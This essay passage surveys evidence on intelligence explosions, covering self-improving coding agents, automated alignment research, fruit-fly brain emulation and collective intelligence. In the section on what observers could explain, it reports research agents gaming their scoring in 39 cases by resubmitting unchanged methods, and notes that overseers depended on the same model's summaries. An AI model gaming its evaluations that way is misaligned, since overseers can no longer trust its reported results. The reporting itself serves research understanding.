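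The Darwin Gödel Machine also relied on a hand-written procedure that turned test logs into an instruction about what to change next. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the agents rewrite this procedure too. A hyperagent contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits both the task agent and itself. The researchers wanted self-improvement to work outside programming as well. An agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing itself, which isn't true of an agent that gets better at writing poetry.

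On coding, hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine, so their extra freedom brought no obvious advantage, but it helped on other tasks. When hyperagents had to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers, their accuracy rose from 0 to 71 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for a human-designed reviewing agent. The starting agent scored zero only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the rise came from learning to use the right one.

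Zhang and colleagues then tested hyperagents' skill at making improvements separately from their skill at doing a task. They took hyperagents that had evolved on paper reviewing and on training simulated robots, gave them a new task (grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems), and froze their meta agents. In 50 rounds, the original meta agent typically produced no improvement, while the evolved ones typically raised the score from 0 to 63 per cent. Moving only the meta agent to the new task raised the score by 62 points, and moving only the task agent raised it by 10. The starting score of zero was again due to a formatting failure, but the original meta agent usually couldn't fix even that, so the evolved ones had learned something useful about making improvements.

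This advantage did not compound. The evolved hyperagents reached 64 per cent when the researchers let them keep rewriting their meta agents for 200 rounds. Hyperagents that started from scratch reached 61 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The evolved meta agents had reached 63 per cent in 50 rounds while frozen, so 150 more rounds, with self-improvement switched on, would have added about one point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that gains get harder as scores rise, which is true of most tests. They say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. They again kept the language model, the tasks and the scoring fixed.

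### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, uses a similar search but works on programs other than itself. The user describes a problem, writes a simple first program and usually supplies an evaluator, code that scores proposed solutions. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, the system keeps a population of programs, and a language model changes some of the better ones. The evaluator runs and scores the results, and the best correct programs join the population, where they can be changed further. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system also keeps some variety in the population, for example by letting separate groups of programs evolve side by side, so that one early success doesn't crowd out everything else.

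*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists applications of AlphaEvolve to data-centre scheduling, circuit design, compiler output and the low-level code for multiplying matrices. Training a language model consists largely of multiplying matrices, so faster code would help developers train the next model, which they could then use inside AlphaEvolve. People would have to complete this loop, and each round would take as long as training a new model.

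AlphaEvolve doesn't improve itself within a single run, because writing a better scheduling program doesn't make it better at writing scheduling programs. The method has worked on many kinds of problem, but each solution is mostly useful for its own problem, and the gains from it are limited. A scheduler, for instance, can't recover more computing power than the data centre was wasting.

Deciding what to ask for takes human effort too. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. An evaluator with a loophole will reward programs that exploit it, and AlphaEvolve cannot detect that they aren't what the user wanted. The search seems easier to reproduce, since the open-source system *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine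 benchmark problems.

### Faster training code

In a test closer to its own work, Anthropic gives each new model it releases some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

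The increase from 3 to 52 is a little over four doublings in eleven months, but the test does not feed the faster code back into Claude. The two figures come from different models, and Anthropic developed the newer one between the two measurements. The results show that a component of AI research now requires far fewer resources, which is one condition for a runaway loop.

It is hard to say whether performance on this test is levelling off. Claude Opus 4 had already cut the running time by two-thirds, and Mythos Preview cut it by 98 per cent, so only 2 per cent of the original time is left to save. But halving that remainder would double the speed-up from 52-fold to 104-fold, which would look like major progress. The hardware will eventually set a limit. Gains may also be smaller on code that engineers have already spent months tuning, because a 52-fold speed-up is possible only if the starting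 code is at least 52 times slower than it needs to be.

### Automated alignment research

Anthropic has also given its agents research problems that are more open-ended than making code faster. In April 2026 it reported that agents had tried to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Clubic's *L'IA qui crée l'IA* describes how two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers in a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours. The comparison was not equal, because 800 hours is about ten times what two people work in an ordinary week. The agents designed all the experiments themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the measure of success.

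In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) applied the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including deception, flattery (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and revealing private information. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper explaining it, and used it to train a small model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents shared their results and tried again until their scores stopped rising or 48 hours had passed.

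The leading method improved behaviour on all ten problems, including on benchmarks the agents had never seen. The gains persisted when the researchers applied their selected methods to models up to 4.7 times as large. But the agents did not eliminate these failures, only reduced them. In two runs that Chen and colleagues used to study flattery, for example, the agents closed 23 and 29 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score.

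Chen and colleagues also gave 28 researchers with experience in AI safety up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it. However, the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help. This suggests that their advantage came more from how many methods they could try than from where they started.

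The agents in these experiments trained small models that never did any research, so the self-improvement loop was not closed. A further experiment came closer to closing it. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. This version was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 but had not yet received most of its training in good behaviour. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 training examples to raise the early version's score on an automated behaviour test to 65 per cent. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72 per cent.

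Sonnet 5 thus did useful work in preparing a more capable model, Opus 4.8, but it improved that model's alignment and not its intelligence. Chen and colleagues did not have the improved Opus 4.8 train anything, so the experiment covered only one step of a possible series. They also chose problems that existing tests could measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that other parts of alignment research are much harder to judge, and that automated work on them could contain errors that both humans and agents miss.

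### Open-ended research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that most experiments on automated AI research give agents a fixed score to improve. The same limitation may affect the evidence on Anthropic's own rate of progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that this rate had roughly doubled, but Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers.

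Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions from two unpublished research papers so that no agent could look up the answers. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when the data given to a particular kind of model has changed. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for the language model and additional computing power to write a paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as if for a leading conference.

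The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed earlier work, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who predicted the outcome beforehand wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' main weakness was deciding what to do. They began with reasonable ideas, much like those of the original authors, but abandoned the ambitious ones after small, inconclusive experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their language-model credit unspent. They also asked other AI systems to review their drafts. These AI reviewers raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding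 caveats.

Kirgis and colleagues think AI reviewers could speed up progress if they reliably recognise good research, because developers could train agents against them. But both papers were bad, so nobody can tell from them whether the reviewers recognise quality or would reject any paper.

The result also calls for caution because it rests on only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and had their own answers to the same questions. On the other hand, the agents had some human help, including an extra day and a request to rewrite their papers more clearly. Another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also run on one of the questions and showed nearly all the same failures. Kirgis and colleagues had not yet tested newer models such as Claude Opus 5. They also don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended questions. If most of it consists of improving scores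 on fixed measures, agents might speed it up a great deal even if they can't write good papers.

### Did the loops speed up?

A finite-time singularity would require generation times to shrink towards zero, but in these experiments they may grow. The Darwin Gödel Machine gave an agent more tasks if it did well on the early ones, so better agents took longer to test. Chen and colleagues expect a similar problem in alignment research. Their agents could try hundreds of methods because each needed only half an hour of training. But some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and researchers would need many long runs to measure them.

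Still, these experiments can't rule out runaway self-improvement. They lasted days or weeks on modest budgets, and those in which agents repeatedly rewrote themselves kept the language model fixed, which probably limits how far the agents can improve. An experiment in which each model trained its successor would be a much better test, but it would be far more expensive, and more dangerous if it worked.

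### What the observers could explain

Researchers ran all these experiments on computers they controlled, so in Hutter's terms they were outsiders who could record every step. They could also rerun an experiment with one part removed, which someone watching a real transition could not do.

For agents that rewrote their own code, these records allowed fairly good explanations. The Darwin Gödel Machine had learned to view and edit parts of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best, changes whose benefits any programmer would understand. The hyperagents had written a program to track their scores and a memory to store conclusions. One entry in that memory records that an earlier change had "over-corrected" the paper reviewer, which then accepted 94 per cent of papers. Zhang and colleagues showed by experiment that the evolved meta agents were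 responsible for the gains on mathematics. They credit the memory and score-tracking in particular, but they based this on their reading of the code and did not test it separately.

The alignment experiments were harder to explain. Chen and colleagues' agents produced 1,601 methods, too many for people to check by rerunning them. Even reading the agents' short papers at one an hour would take a person about 40 working weeks. The researchers therefore used Claude to compare each paper with the code, sort and rate the methods, and look for cheating. It found 39 cases of cheating, most of which involved resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. People could read any individual record, but their understanding of the whole depended partly on summaries by the same model that had done the research. Hutter's outsiders would face a more severe version of this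 problem once they could no longer watch all the recordings.

People can also disagree about what a complete record means. Kirgis and colleagues had the full logs of agents that worked at a pace they could follow, on questions that some of the researchers had studied for months. They still disagreed about whether the agents had failed because they lacked creativity, had poor judgement, or got locked into their early conclusions.

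## Evidence on brain emulation and human enhancement

Hutter's insiders are scanned human minds. Outsiders could question them more easily than they can question AI agents, because the insiders would remember being human. Nobody has copied a human mind this way yet. Researchers have mapped the whole brain of a fruit fly and built simplified working models of it, but the largest piece of human brain they have mapped in similar detail is about the size of a poppy seed.

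### From a dead brain to a running program

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, drew up a roadmap that people in the field still use as a starting point. It has three steps:

1. Preserve and scan. Technicians fix a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph every slice with an electron microscope.
2. Reconstruct and interpret. Software follows each neuron from slice to slice and finds its synapses, the contacts through which it signals to other neurons, while people correct the mistakes. The result is a wiring diagram, or connectome. Researchers then have to estimate what each connection does.
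3. Simulate. A computer calculates the activity of all the neurons from moment to moment and exchanges signals with a real or simulated body.

Interpreting a brain scan is difficult because an electron microscope shows which neurons connect but very little about the molecules that make a connection strong or weak. Recordings from the living brain could supply some of this information, but they have to be made before scanning destroys the brain. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal at once. The best attempts cover about 80 per cent of the brain of a larval zebrafish and half the neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. Most recordings take between 1 and 30 readings a second, too few to detect every time a neuron fires.

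Zanichelli and colleagues also distinguish an emulation from a simulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original by any means, whereas an emulation produces them through the same internal causes. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, the model would probably invent an answer, while an emulation would remember the event or report that it couldn't.

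### How much detail is enough?

Simulating every molecule in a brain would require little understanding of how the brain works, because the right behaviour should follow from the physics, but nobody could collect the data or run the program. Ordinary computers could run a model of whole brain regions, but its designers would have to know what each region does. Most of the experts who met in Oxford to discuss the roadmap expected the right level of detail to be between these two, near the detailed electrical behaviour of single neurons.

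Researchers still disagree about what a brain emulation must include. Zanichelli and colleagues list hormones, the brain's non-neuronal cells and the diffusion of signalling molecules among the possible requirements. They rated existing brain models on ten kinds of realism and found that none did well on all ten.

The best reason for pessimism about brain emulation is the slow progress in modelling the worm C. elegans. It has only 302 neurons, and researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986, yet the best models still reproduce only basic behaviours. This is partly because some of its neurons influence each other through chemicals that spread outside the synapses, so the wiring alone is a poor predictor of how activity travels. However, a very crude model of the fruit fly's brain has worked surprisingly well, which is the best reason for optimism.

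### The fly's wiring diagram

Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, mapped the brain of one adult female fruit fly. Software traced the neurons through microscope images, then research groups, two dedicated teams and volunteers corrected the tracing. The map has 139,255 neurons with 54.5 million synapses between them. The wiring is measured, with some errors in detecting synapses, but the chemical each neuron uses to signal is a software prediction from the images. That chemical largely determines whether a neuron excites or inhibits its neighbours.

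The strong connections largely matched those in an earlier map of part of another fly's brain, so researchers can learn a good deal about other flies from a map of one. The main neurons of the mushroom body, which flies need for learning smells, varied much more. Emulating a generic fly may therefore be realistic, but a copy that kept a particular fly's memories would probably need a map of that fly's brain.

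In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned an earlier version of the map into a working model of 127,400 neurons. Every neuron follows the same rule. Its voltage rests at −52 millivolts. Signals from other neurons push the voltage up or down in proportion to the number of connecting synapses, and it then drifts back. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and signals to the neurons it connects to. Shiu and colleagues set only the strength of a single synapse themselves and took the other constants from earlier work.

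They tested the model on feeding and antenna cleaning, two simple behaviours whose inputs and outputs biologists already knew. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube) fired in every run. After they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only one run out of 100, so the result depended on the real wiring.

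They also compared the model with living flies, using light to switch on 106 types of neuron one at a time. The model had predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis. Ten of them did, as did four types that it had not predicted. The model was therefore right for 95 per cent of the types, but predicting no extension for every type would have been right for 87 per cent. Across all 164 predictions that they could check, the model was right 91 per cent of the time, or 84 per cent without the light experiment.

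The model's mistakes show what the wiring leaves out. All its neurons are silent by default, so inhibiting them has no effect unless something has already excited them. The model also handled one neuron badly that seems to work by releasing slow chemical signals. It doesn't simulate hunger or learning, and it keeps no memory of what happened a minute ago.

### The embodied fly of 2026

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video in which a virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. Its chief executive seemed to confirm on social media that the company had uploaded a fly. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) makes a more modest claim and explains how the demonstration works. Every 15 milliseconds, a program converts events in the virtual world, such as contact with sugar, into activity in the sensory neurons of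 Shiu's brain model. It then reads a few of the model's output neurons, which control actions such as turning, walking forward and grooming. Separate controllers convert those commands into movements of a simulated body with 87 joints.

Eon Systems compares this to driving a car by its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. The body's shape comes from an X-ray scan of a real fly, and the brain's wiring comes from the map. But engineers chose by hand how strongly a stimulus excites the sensory neurons and how far an output neuron turns the fly. The walking comes from controllers already trained to imitate real flies. The model also includes a visual system, whose activity Eon Systems describes as "somewhat 'decorative'" because it hardly affects the fly's behavior.

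Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who want brain emulation to succeed. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body already able to balance, walk and groom can hide a bad brain model, because it turns almost any signal into plausible behaviour. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga similarly said that any random network connected to the body this way might produce a walking fly. Shiu, who now works for the company, agreed that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

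Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington illustrated this criticism in *The digital sphinx* by attaching a network based on the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly. They left the worm network fixed and trained two other networks to translate between it and the fly's senses and muscles. The fly walked, even though a worm's nervous system does not control legs. The result shows that convincing movement is weak evidence that a brain emulation is accurate, at least when researchers have trained the networks connecting it to the body.

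The peer reviewers agreed with the warning but wanted more controls. Brunton's team had not tried replacing the worm's network with a random one, and because worms crawl rhythmically, the worm's network might have supplied a useful rhythm. One reviewer also asked how the team could have told from the trained model alone that it was meaningless if they hadn't already known the brain came from a worm. Hutter's outsiders would have the same problem with any virtual society they hadn't watched being built.

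Other work from 2026 has the same ambiguity. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, gave a network the exact wiring of the fly's brain and trained it by trial and error to move a simulated body. A network with this wiring can evidently learn to move like a fly, but it may not do so the way flies do. A map of the fly's entire nervous system that followed in June suggests that local circuits spread through the body help control behaviour, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, and a model of the brain alone would leave those circuits out.

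Better tests would examine what happens inside the model. Real flies track their heading with a ring of neurons, in which a bump of activity moves round as the fly turns. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* suggests checking whether an uploaded fly has that bump. The Carboncopies Foundation would also ask whether the copy has an individual fly's memories. Nobody can yet read such memories from a preserved brain, and a campaign by brain-preservation researchers offers a $100,000 prize for the first convincing demonstration.

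### A cubic millimetre of mouse

Researchers have mapped the wiring and recorded the activity of the same small piece of a mouse's brain. The main paper on the project is *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025). The team showed natural videos to a mouse and measured the responses of more than 70,000 neurons over 14 scans, never all at once. They then sliced and mapped the same cubic millimetre of tissue, which contains about 500 million synapses and, according to the Allen Institute, around four kilometres of nerve fibre. The project took seven years and covered about 0.2 per cent of the brain.

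*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes a neural network trained on these recordings that could predict how the mouse's neurons would respond to kinds of images absent from its training data. The network based its predictions on the neurons' past responses rather than on their wiring, so it is closer to the language model with the diary than to an emulation.

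Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (2025) reports a much larger simulation, of the mouse cortex, run on a supercomputer. Other groups have run simplified networks that approach the size of a human brain. Nobody has a wiring diagram of a whole mouse cortex, so the modellers had to infer most of the connections from partial data. These simulations show that computers can handle networks of this size, but they aren't copies of any animal's brain.

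### What a mouse or a human would cost

The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated in 2023 that 20 electron microscopes could image a whole mouse brain in about five years for $200–300 million. Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that human proofreading was estimated to cost a further $7–21 billion. AI has since taken over much of this work, and Zanichelli and colleagues think proofreading now costs about as much as imaging. If that holds for an entire brain, imaging and proofreading a mouse brain would cost roughly half a billion dollars.

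The next table scales up their other estimates. The human figures for cost and memory assume that each human neuron costs as much and needs as much memory as the neurons studied so far, which is probably optimistic.

| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Largest sample mapped, as a share of the brain | 0.2% | 0.00007% |
| Data from imaging the whole brain | 1 billion gigabytes | 2,000–2,800 billion gigabytes |
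| Map at $100 per neuron | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| Map at $1 per neuron | $70 million | $86 billion |
| Memory to run a simple model | 1–2 terabytes | 1,300–2,600 terabytes |

Recent zebrafish projects paid about $100 per neuron, compared with an estimated $16,500 for the original worm map. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that the cost will fall towards $1 by 2030. The cost has halved only about every five years since 1986, and at that rate it would reach $1 around 2060. The proofreading software may make the faster fall possible, but nobody has yet shown it working on a whole mammalian brain.

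Time is as much of an obstacle as money. In the Wellcome estimate, 20 microscopes would take five years to image a mouse brain. At that rate, they would take at least 10,000 years to image a human brain. Finishing in five years would require more than 40,000 microscopes, or a much faster method such as X-ray imaging. Besides a map, an emulation requires knowing how the neurons behave. None of these estimates includes the cost of finding that out, which is the part that has held up emulation of the worm for forty years.

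The online summary of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* says that faithful emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons, such as those of flies and bees, might be possible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. Eon Systems aims to emulate a complete mouse brain within two years, according to *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*. That seems very unlikely, because the largest sample mapped so far is a five-hundredth of a mouse brain and nobody has yet validated an emulation of a fly brain.

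### How copies could start an explosion

An emulation could start an explosion because people can do things with software that they can't do with a living brain.

One of these is copying. Raising and training a scientist takes more than twenty years, but copying an emulated one would take only as long as a file transfer. The first copies would still be expensive to run. By the table's memory figures, one emulated person would fill the memory of 4,500 to 9,000 of the best AI chips of 2025, so a data centre with 100,000 such chips could hold 11 to 22 people. Mass copying would have to wait for cheaper memory or for models that need less of it.

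Emulations could also run faster than people, with the effects on subjective time that Hutter described. Zanichelli and colleagues regard memory and communication as tighter bottlenecks than processing power, so the rate at which chips can exchange data is likely to limit how fast emulations of large brains can run.

The third possibility, experimentation, is the only one that could make an individual more intelligent. Researchers could save a copy of an emulation, change how readily certain synapses strengthen, test the altered copy on some problems, and keep the change if it helped. The self-improving agents described in the last section worked this way. Because the emulations could do the research themselves, each improvement could help them find the next one. However, the experiments could be ethically appalling if every failure left behind a confused or suffering person.

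### Hanson, Shulman and Yudkowsky

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) works out the consequences of copying and speed in the most detail. He assumes that people learn to copy brains well before they understand them, so nobody can improve an emulation much. Employers then copy the best workers until an extra copy earns only what it costs to run. Hanson expects copies of fewer than a thousand people to make up most of the population, and a typical emulation to run at about a thousand times human speed. Because factories can make workers, the economy grows as fast as it can build computers. In an earlier estimate that Hutter quotes, Hanson suggested that the economy might double every month, or even every week.

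An economy that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold in a year. This would look like a singularity to outsiders, even though it is ordinary exponential growth and no one in the economy is much cleverer than a gifted human. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would experience each month as about 83 years, so economic growth would seem slower to it than it does to people today.

Hanson's emulations mostly compete in markets. In 2010, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that copies of the same person might cooperate far more closely, because they would share values and could trust one another. Some might accept deletion once a job was done, because the group would carry on. Shulman called such groups superorganisms. He thought evolutionary pressure would favour them and that they could override everyone else's values, though they might also help solve global coordination problems.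 If he is right, one well-organised group could gain power much faster than Hanson's model of competing firms suggests.

The speed of the transition would also depend on which of the three steps came last. In another paper from 2010, Shulman and Sandberg considered what happens if software arrives after the hardware to run it has become plentiful. Thousands or millions of copies could then start work almost at once. If cheap computers came last, the first emulations would be slow, rare and expensive, and society would have years to adjust. Small brains so far seem closer to the first case, since a single modern chip can already simulate an insect-sized nervous system and researchers are waiting for biological data. For human brains, judging by the chip numbers above, both the hardware and the biological data still seem to be missing.

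Yudkowsky doubted that improved brains would start an intelligence explosion. In a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, he compared upgrading a human brain to turning a bird into a jumbo jet through small changes, each of which has to leave the bird alive and flying. Building an aeroplane from scratch is also hard, but easier than that. He expected the explosion to come from AI that its designers, including the AI itself, could rewrite freely. On this view, emulated scientists would matter mainly because they could build such an AI sooner.

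Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether people could copy a brain they didn't understand. Shiu's model of the fly brain suggests that they couldn't copy it very well. The model failed where its designers didn't know what the neurons were doing, and a bigger map wouldn't have told them. Emulating a human brain faithfully would probably require knowing enough about neurons to make useful changes to them, in which case the period of unimproved copies would be shorter than Hanson expects.

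### AI might arrive first

Researchers trying to emulate the brain might learn enough to borrow its methods before they could copy it. A program that used the brain's way of learning would not need a complete map of the brain or a particular person's memories. Bostrom warned in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that work on emulation could produce brain-inspired AI first, and that this might be harder to control than either a faithful copy of a brain or an AI that people had designed from clear principles.

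So far AI development has relied on neuroscience even less than this. Today's language models use networks only loosely inspired by neurons, and neuroscience now benefits more from AI than AI does from neuroscience, as researchers use AI to trace neurons when mapping brains. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI for cognitive work. This seems plausible, since a data centre that could hold 22 emulated people can already serve a great many users of a language model. Human emulation therefore seems more likely to be made possible by an intelligence explosion than to start one. That could change if governments stopped AI research and let neuroscience continue.

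### Slower routes

Genetic enhancement would be slower still. Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2014 that selecting the most promising of ten embryos could raise a child's IQ by at most about 11.5 points, and that selecting from a hundred would raise this limit to only about 19. These figures assume genetic predictions far better than any now available. Each round of selection takes a human generation, whereas the AI loops in the last section took hours or days. Better scientists could still speed up work on the other routes, but the small gains and long waits are consistent with Hutter's doubt that genetic engineering could produce a singularity.

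Brain-computer interfaces avoid the wait for a new generation, but they connect to very little of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues note that recordings of single neurons in people come only from clinical settings and tiny brain regions. In 2023 a team at Stanford decoded a paralysed woman's attempts to speak at 62 words a minute, less than half the speed of normal conversation. Hutter's objection that the brain itself has a fixed capacity would apply even with a perfect interface.

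### A witness who used to be human

An emulated human could in principle tell outsiders what an intelligence explosion was like from the inside. It would know from its own past what outsiders would find confusing, as would an augmented person who reported back.

Outsiders would first have to check that it was an emulation, and not a simulation that had learned from someone's letters and videos. Such a simulation would also report childhood memories, and like the language model with the diary, it might invent the parts it lacked. Relatives could catch a crude imitation by asking about events that nobody had written down. No relatives could check reports about the inside world, so outsiders would need evidence that the copy's internal activity matched the original brain's. The fly researchers are still arguing about how to get such evidence for an insect.

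Emulations that improved themselves would also become less human with every change, but saved copies could partly help outsiders understand them. If an emulation saved a copy of itself before each improvement, the newest version could explain events to the previous one, which could explain them to the one before that, and so on back to a version that still thought like an outsider. Each version would only have to explain events to a mind slightly different from its own. Some detail would be lost at every step, though, and the last version would have no way to check the account it received against the original.

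## Studies of collective intelligence in people and AI agents

A self-improving AI agent and an edited brain emulation are single minds that improve, but a group might become more intelligent even if none of its members did. Hutter allows for this when he imagines insiders who use extra computing power to add more minds instead of speeding up the existing ones.

### Three kinds of group

The oldest proposal is the global brain. Since the 1990s the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen has argued that the Internet and its users are turning into something like a single brain, in which people act as neurons and the links between web pages act as synapses. A brain learns partly by strengthening the connections it uses. In 1996 Heylighen and Johan Bollen built a web of 150 common nouns that learned in the same way. Visitors clicked from one word to another that seemed related, and every click strengthened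 that link. The links were random at first, but without any visitor planning it, they gradually came to connect words with related meanings.

In a 2012 commentary on Chalmers's article, Heylighen argued that an isolated AI could not undergo an intelligence explosion, because intelligence depends on constant interaction with the world. He expected the singularity to come from the whole network of people and machines.

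Veitas and Weinbaum (2014), in *A World of Views*, similarly describe society as a super-organism shaped far more by the interactions among its members than by their individual traits. They prefer the term "intelligence expansion", which covers slow growth as well as explosions, and date its beginning to the first toolmakers about 2.5 million years ago. In one of their examples, knowing how to grow food allowed people to settle, settlements created new problems such as storage and waste, and solving those problems produced more knowledge. They add that our understanding now lags behind the changes we cause, so the same feedback can make society more fragile.

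A second proposal concerns organisations of people and machines, such as a company whose employees direct AI agents. People can design and redesign such an organisation, unlike the Internet as a whole, and can easily test small versions. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI systems. On average, the pairs did better than the person alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. They did relatively well at creating things and badly at making decisions.

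The third proposal is a society made up only of AI agents, though people may own them. It could grow very quickly because software is easy to copy. Genewein and colleagues, who list agent collectives among their routes to superintelligence, calculate that ten more years of current trends would multiply effective computing power by ten billion. Each AI program that can run today could then have more copies than there are people.

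### An explosion without a single mind

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) draw on all three proposals in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They expect the next intelligence explosion to be plural and social, with billions of people interacting with even more AI agents, and believe it has already begun. They think the usual picture of a single machine that improves itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong.

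The argument is mainly historical. Primates became more intelligent as their social groups grew. Language let people build on knowledge without rediscovering it, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions carry out plans that outlasted everyone involved. On this account, each step created a new kind of group without changing individual brains much. AI agents could take the next step by copying themselves, giving each copy part of a problem and combining the results. A copy that got stuck could start its own group.

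Evans and colleagues want as much effort to go into institutions for AI agents as into the agents themselves. For example, a labour department's AI might audit the program a company uses to hire people.

The historical examples show that groups can achieve things no member could. But they unfolded over thousands or millions of years, so they are "explosions" in a much looser sense than Good had in mind. The contrast between one mind and many is also less clear for software than for people. If an agent splits into a thousand copies for an afternoon and then merges their results, whether a society or a single mind did the work depends partly on how those terms are defined.

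In 2012, Hutter accepted that larger societies can produce more inventions per year, and that an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. But he thought it was not obvious how this scales to unbounded size, and he saw no clear positive correlation between the number of individuals who take part in a decision and the quality of the result.

Adding voters to a group can make its majority decisions more or less accurate. If members judge independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 11 will be right about 75 per cent of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98 per cent. If each member is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 101 will be wrong about 98 per cent of the time. Copies of the same AI model also tend to make the same mistakes, and when they do, the thousandth copy adds almost nothing to the group's accuracy. Voting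 can also only choose among answers that somebody has already thought of.

Cities offer better evidence for growth without an obvious limit, and Evans and colleagues expect intelligence to grow like a city. In 2007 Luís Bettencourt and colleagues found that the number of new patents in American urban areas rises with population to the power of 1.27, so doubling the population gives about 2.4 times as many patents, or a fifth more per person. They pointed out that if such output also drove population growth, an exponent above 1 would lead to a finite-time singularity, as in the growth equation for AI. However, inventive people move to big cities, which probably explains part of the effect. Patent counts also measure only how many ideas a city produces, not whether it can solve harder problems than its cleverest inhabitants can.

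### Do groups have a general intelligence?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern as a general factor of intelligence. In 2010 Anita Woolley and four colleagues tested 699 people in two studies to see whether groups show the same pattern. In the first, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and bargaining over limited resources, and then played draughts against a computer. In the second, 152 groups of two to five people did more tasks and finished with an architectural design exercise.

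Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. In the first study, one factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in scores and the second factor for only 18 per cent, which is similar to the pattern for individuals. A group's score on the first factor predicted how well it played draughts, with a correlation of about 0.5.

Across both studies, the group factor correlated surprisingly weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with that of the most intelligent member (0.19). It correlated more strongly with how well members could read emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26). Where the researchers had recorded the conversations, groups dominated by a few speakers did worse (a correlation of −0.41).

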